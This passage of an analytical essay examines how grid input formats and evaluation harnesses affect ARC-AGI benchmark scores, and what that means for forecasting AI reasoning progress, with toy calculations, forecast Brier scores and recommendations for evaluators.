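Banwait also ran Sarbloh on all 25 public games, once without the briefing and map and once with them. The model was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model small enough to run on one graphics processor.

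| | Without briefing and map | With briefing and map |
|---|---|---|
| Levels finished, of 183 | 143 | 138 |
| Average score | 59.4 | 63.5 |
| Running time | 8.2 hours | 5.4 hours |

The agent scored higher with the briefing, despite finishing fewer levels, because it wasted fewer actions on the levels it finished. But that run also had extra safeguards and different memory settings, and Banwait says the comparison doesn't measure the effect of perception. Even without the briefing, the model received a picture of the board along with a text grid, so neither run shows how it would have done with text alone.

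In the run without briefings, 72% of the lost points were lost on levels the agent never finished, and Banwait blames perception for all of these losses. Banwait read the records of these levels and found that the agent often had false beliefs, such as that one game was impossible to solve. Banwait calls this "perceptual misinduction", a term that includes wrong beliefs about what an object does as well as what it is. A player usually has to learn what an object does by experimenting, so many of these errors could equally well count as failures of reasoning.

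Sarbloh's score on the hidden games of the Kaggle competition rose from 0.27 to 16.53 over a series of versions. Longer-lasting notes helped raise it from 6.06 to 10.98. Adding the full briefing system helped raise it to 16.53, but that version also changed how the agent stored what it had learned and which parts of its history it dropped. The second-place system in the competition's first round showed its model pictures and scored only 0.87, so replacing text with pictures was not enough for the smaller models that the competition allows.

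## What this means for forecasting reasoning progress

People who forecast AI progress from benchmarks usually take a low score as a sign of weak reasoning and a sudden rise as a leap in reasoning. If the input format is holding scores down, they will underestimate reasoning until that limit is removed, then overestimate how much reasoning has improved. Two examples with invented numbers show how large these errors can be.

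### Toy example 1: more puzzles become readable

Suppose every version of a model solves 90% of the puzzles it can read. The first version can read only small grids, which make up 20% of the puzzles, so it scores 0.90 × 0.20 = 18%. A later version can read 95% of the puzzles, so it scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%.

A forecaster who treats the 18% as a measure of reasoning will think the model can't solve most of these problems, although it would solve 90% of them if it could read them. When the score rises to 85.5%, the forecaster will think reasoning has improved almost fivefold, when it hasn't improved at all. The forecaster will then be about right on how well the model reasons but badly wrong on how fast its reasoning is improving, and might expect equally fast gains on problems written in ordinary prose, which the model could read all along. Even on this benchmark, better reading can add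 only another 4.5 points.

The score curve alone can't reveal the mistake, because a model that could always read every puzzle would produce the same curve if its reasoning improved from 18% to 85.5%. Splitting the scores by puzzle size would separate the two cases:

| What improved | Small puzzles, before | Large puzzles, before | Small puzzles, after | Large puzzles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
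| Only reading | 90% | 0% | 90% | 84% |
| Only reasoning | 18% | 18% | 85.5% | 85.5% |

Bober-Irizar's solve rates look more like the first row. But they would also look like this if large puzzles needed more reasoning, so a forecaster also needs human solve rates by puzzle size.

### Toy example 2: copying 900 cells

Suppose again that a model has every rule right but sometimes gets a cell wrong. If each cell is right with probability p, independently of the others, a 30 by 30 grid is perfect with probability p⁹⁰⁰.

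| Accuracy per cell | Average wrong cells in a 900-cell grid | Perfect 900-cell grids | Perfect 100-cell grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9 | 0.01% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 41% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 91% | 99% |

The error rate falls by the same factor from each row to the next, but the score on large grids rises from almost zero to 41% and then to 91%. A forecaster who saw only that score would probably report a breakthrough. A second attempt, which ARC allows, would raise the 41% score to 65% if the two attempts were independent.

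The calculation is the same if the 900 items are steps of reasoning instead of cells. Any long task that allows no mistakes should produce a sudden rise, so such a rise isn't evidence of a format problem in particular.

The wrong answers would be more informative. At 99.9% accuracy per cell, about 62% of the failed grids would have exactly one wrong cell, while a model with the wrong rule would usually get more cells wrong. But a single slip can also make many cells wrong, because a model that skips a row puts everything below it in the wrong place.

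### Forecasts and outcomes

Three websites host public, dated forecasts about ARC. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open ask people for probabilities, dates or scores, and people on Manifold bet play money. The forecasts below come from Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* and a later Metaculus question; Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025); and Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* and *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*.

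The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will an AI reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1? | July 2026 (Metaculus) | December 2024 | – |
| Will the best 2025 competition entry score 20–30% on ARC-AGI-2? | 54%, November 2025 (Good Judgment Open) | Yes, 24% | 0.21 |
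| What will be the highest ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027? | 96.5%, July 2026 (Metaculus) | 95.8% so far | – |
| Will a model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3 before July 2026? | 15%, June 2026 (Manifold) | No | 0.02 |
| Will a model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027? | 52%, June 2026 (Manifold) | Yes, September 2026 | 0.23 |
| Will a model match the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026? | 16%, May 2026 (Manifold) | Depends on the harness | 0.71 or 0.03 |

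The biggest clear miss was on ARC-AGI-1, where the event came a year and a half earlier than forecast, but only four people had made a forecast. The two ARC-AGI-2 forecasts did well, but under easy conditions, since Good Judgment Open's question closed as the competition was ending and the other forecast was made when scores were already high. According to Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% by February 2026.

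The last row shows how much a forecast's accuracy can depend on test conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the human baseline of 100% with the harness that uses its developer's memory features. On the standard harness, the best score so far is 79%. The question leaves the evaluation to the benchmark's creators, who now report both harnesses. The 16% forecast was bad if the GPT-6.2 Astra result counts, but good if only the standard harness counts and no model reaches 100% on it this month.

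### What ARC Prize expected

In December 2024, ARC Prize expected that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computation. That prediction was correct for the o3 that OpenAI released, which scored 6.5% at its high setting.

In June 2025, when the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 8.6%, ARC Prize published *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. The foundation took the uniformly poor results as a strong sign that all leading systems shared limitations, and it declared "very confidently" that AGI still needed new ideas. Within six months, the best commercial model scored 37.6%, and another system passed 80% soon after.

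The statement about new ideas isn't strictly wrong, because ARC Prize doesn't regard a high score as AGI. The rise may also have required new ideas, such as the refinement loops that ARC Prize expected in late 2025 to push AI reasoning further in 2026. But the low scores gave little evidence of how long the limit would last. If the systems all had trouble with the input, their scores would also be uniformly low, although the same systems scored up to 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1 in the same format.

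*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard as a better measure of progress toward AGI than any other its author knew. A forecaster who follows that advice but misunderstands why the score is low will also misjudge when AGI will arrive.

ARC Prize also got one prediction about ARC-AGI-3 wrong. Before the launch, it expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they could finish, so that action efficiency would keep separating the two. It later found that leading models tended to be either stuck or, once they understood how a game worked, about as efficient as people. A score can therefore also jump when a model comes to understand a game, even if it reads the board no better than before.

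### Forecasters were too slow on other tests too

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that they were no better on tests without grids. This suggests that mistaking format limits for reasoning limits was not the main reason people underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too.

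Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, which is unrelated to grid inputs.

Todd blames two mistakes for why his forecasts underestimated progress. He didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

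The logarithmic rule would have worked fairly well for ARC-AGI-2. The best commercial model's score rose from 8.6% in June 2025 to 37.6% in December, a factor of 4.4 in six months. At that pace it would have reached 100% about four months later. The rule can't hold near the top of the scale, but a forecaster who used it in December would rightly have expected very high scores by spring. The forecaster would not have known whether models had improved at reading the input or at reasoning.

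Todd's first mistake counts against discounting sudden jumps. When o3's ARC-AGI-1 result came out, ARC Prize wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would have to change, and Bober-Irizar warned within days that the jump might be partly a threshold effect. He may well have been right about the cause, but a forecaster who therefore expected progress to return to its old pace would have been less accurate over the next 18 months than one who took the jump at face value.

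Forecasters haven't always underestimated progress, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at five benchmarks related to AI research and found that the median forecast for 2025 was mostly accurate. The respondents were mainly junior AI professionals who already expected rapid progress, so they may not represent forecasters in general.

### Who used the format argument beforehand

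At least two people argued before o3's jump that the input format was lowering ARC scores. In June 2024, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Chollet that models saw a puzzle only as a string of JSON, which people would also find hard. He suggested that models trained on images from the start might do much better within a year.

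Chollet replied that ARC grids are small, use only ten symbols and are easy to flatten. As evidence, he said a language model trained on some of the puzzles could solve small variations of them, so it had little trouble reading the input. In his view, models failed because every puzzle was new. But his evidence shows only that a model can learn to read a type of grid through practice, not that a general model can read a new one without it.

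Chollet also doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year, but the preview version of o3 scored 87.5% six months later. He had said that how a model reached that score would matter, and OpenAI had trained this one on ARC puzzles. Patel was right that scores might soon rise sharply but wrong about the reason, since o3 made its gains with the puzzles given as text and later did very badly when researchers showed it similar puzzles as images.

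Ryan Greenblatt, the other early advocate, attached probabilities to the argument in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024). He found that GPT-4o couldn't extract the colours from images of grids larger than 12 by 12 and was quite bad at 8 by 8. He listed this, frequent off-by-one errors in code, and trouble with long prompts among the model's weaknesses other than reasoning, though he also described the model as "very dumb".

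He gave an 80% chance that the next generation of models that handle both text and images would substantially improve performance on ARC, and they did. He also gave a 60% chance that, if such a model was much better at basic vision, it would outscore typical online workers when used with his method. Someone would have to run his method on a later model to check that forecast.

In 2026, a trader on Manifold used a similar argument to predict slow progress. The trader complained that models playing ARC-AGI-3 received a huge block of JSON without a picture, and thought they might take about three years to reach the human baseline if the ban on harnesses proved too strict for models that read only text. The trader expected a score of 4–25% by the end of the year, but actual scores are far higher on both harnesses.

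So the format argument has supported both fast and slow forecasts. Someone who believes format is the obstacle still has to guess when it will go away, because a low score can't be used to predict that.

### How much the setup adds

Better prompts, tools and harnesses can reveal ability that a plain test misses, a process researchers call elicitation. In an early example, GPT-4o scored 5% when ARC Prize tested it directly, but Greenblatt got 50% from the same model after six days of work. The comparison is loose because he used 100 public puzzles instead of the semi-private set, allowed three answers to each, and used over 1,000 times as much computation per puzzle as earlier work.

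In his method, GPT-4o wrote thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, and he kept those that reproduced the examples. He showed the model each grid as an image and as text. In later versions, the text also listed connected regions of one colour and the differences between input and output. These are the results as he improved the method:

| Version | Programs per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
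| Simple text grid | 1,024 | 25% |
| Richer text and separate prompts for two kinds of puzzle | 1,024 | 27% |
| Plus differences between input and output | 1,024 | 30% |
| Same, with more programs | 2,048 | 34% |
| All prompt versions together | 5,120 | 37% |
| Plus revision of the most promising programs | about 8,000 | 50% |

With the same number of programs, the richer formats came with a gain of only five points, or five puzzles, and Greenblatt changed the worked examples in the prompt at the same time. Revising the programs added 13 points. For this model, testing and correcting programs therefore seems to have mattered more than a better description of the grid. But even the simplest version answered with programs, so the model didn't have to write out every cell.

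As another example, Chollet told Patel that small language models like Jack Cole's, which had scored about 35% on ARC, got only 1–2% without further training on each test puzzle's own examples. Later results show similar gaps. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI changed two memory settings.

Scores with a good harness might help forecasters predict what later models will do without one. In spring 2026, the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50%. A trader in Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 80% on the public games with a fairly simple harness. Another trader replied that the public games were much easier. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness. Similarly, Greenblatt's 50% with GPT-4o came half a year before o3's 75.7%. These are only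 two cases, and they are easy to pick out in hindsight, but in both the harness score was a better guide to near-future scores than the score without it.

The difference can matter for policy. Greenblatt warned that people who wrongly assume language models won't improve could badly underestimate the dangers. His example was Mike Knoop, who launched ARC Prize with Chollet. Knoop opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, because he didn't expect language models to scale. A forecaster concerned with danger should therefore pay most attention to the best score anyone can get from a model.

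### The case for taking the score at face value

A forecaster predicting how useful models will be may not need to know why a score is low. Much office work arrives as spreadsheets, logs and long documents. If a model can read only 20% of these and handles 90% of what it reads, it completes 18% of the work, and any ability to reason about the rest is of no use to the company using it. On this view, the raw score is the right one to extrapolate, and correcting it for format would make the forecast worse.

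This argument is good when the test and the work use the same format. In tests on real tables, even GPT-5 lost accuracy when researchers shuffled the columns, and it would have the same trouble with a user's badly arranged spreadsheet. Exact copying matters at work too, since one wrong digit can make an invoice useless.

But a company can often remove a format limit cheaply, for example by loading its tables into a database that the model can query. The model's usefulness could then rise as suddenly as the score did in the first toy example. A forecast based only on the plain score would not include this rise, while one based only on the best score would leave out the time companies take to change their software.

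ARC puzzles are also formatted differently from most work. Business tables have headings and familiar words, and few jobs require inferring a rule from unlabelled digits. Greenblatt argued that better vision helps far more on ARC than it would in speeding up research, and that elicitation could raise ARC scores without helping on realistic tasks. ARC Prize itself describes the ARC-AGI-3 games as tightly bounded and says they don't represent the real world's complexity.

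GPT-6 Astra's results partly test whether a large gain on ARC comes with broader gains. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of knowledge, coding and reading. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8% with the same harness. But Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, ranked Astra clearly first.

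In response to Astra's result, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected, and he moved his forecast for AGI closer. Some of the gain may come from better note-taking, because the standard harness keeps only a model's visible notes, and ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense. Good notes also help in real work, so this part of the gain isn't just an artefact of the test, but it isn't better reasoning about a new game either.

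Results on real work would be more informative. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no score for Astra on GDPval, a test of economic work. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the model looked impressive but suspected it would have many problems with open-ended tasks.

Researchers could test the face-value argument by giving many models the same reasoning problems in several formats, along with a set of real office tasks. If the plain scores predicted success at the office tasks better than the best-format scores did, that would be a good reason not to correct for format when forecasting usefulness.

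### What forecasters could ask evaluators to report

The most useful addition for forecasters would be scores for the same items in several formats, such as row order, column order and a list of coordinates. A large gap between those scores would be a sign that the usual score could jump soon. If scores were low in every format, poor reasoning would be a more likely cause, though not a certain one, because a model might read every format badly.

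Rerunning static puzzles in another format need not be expensive. In June 2025, o3 at its high setting cost about 83 cents per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, so running 120 puzzles would have cost around $100. The games in ARC-AGI-3 can cost much more to run. Astra's best run on the standard harness cost about $26,000.

Evaluators could also generate each puzzle at several sizes with the same rule and publish solve rates by size for models and people. This would show whether a new model had improved on small puzzles, which earlier models could already read, or only on large ones. A version with short answers, such as the colour of one cell, would help separate errors in reading the puzzle from errors in writing out the answer.

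Overall scores also don't show how wrong the failed answers were. For each failure, an evaluator could report whether the grid had the right dimensions and how many cells were wrong. If many failures had only one or two wrong cells, that would suggest slips in reading or copying, in which case the score might rise quickly. ARC Prize published o3's attempts and the prompt in December 2024, so outsiders can do this kind of analysis. For secret puzzles, evaluators could publish only the totals to avoid revealing the answers.

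Each score should also come with its test conditions, including the harness, the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize argued in June 2025 that evaluators should always report cost alongside accuracy, because developers can raise a score by paying for more computation.

When evaluators change the scoring, they should publish results under both the old and new rules for a while. ARC Prize changed its human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 while people were betting on a Manifold question, and the person who wrote the question couldn't work out the scores under the original rules. The effect was small, but a larger change could look like progress.

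People who write forecasting questions can avoid some of these problems. Traders on Manifold's question about which lab would first reach 50% disagreed about whether a model using someone else's harness should count. A clearer question would specify the harness and the set of games, and a second question could cover the best score with any tools. The difference between the two forecasts would show how much of the expected progress depends on the setup.
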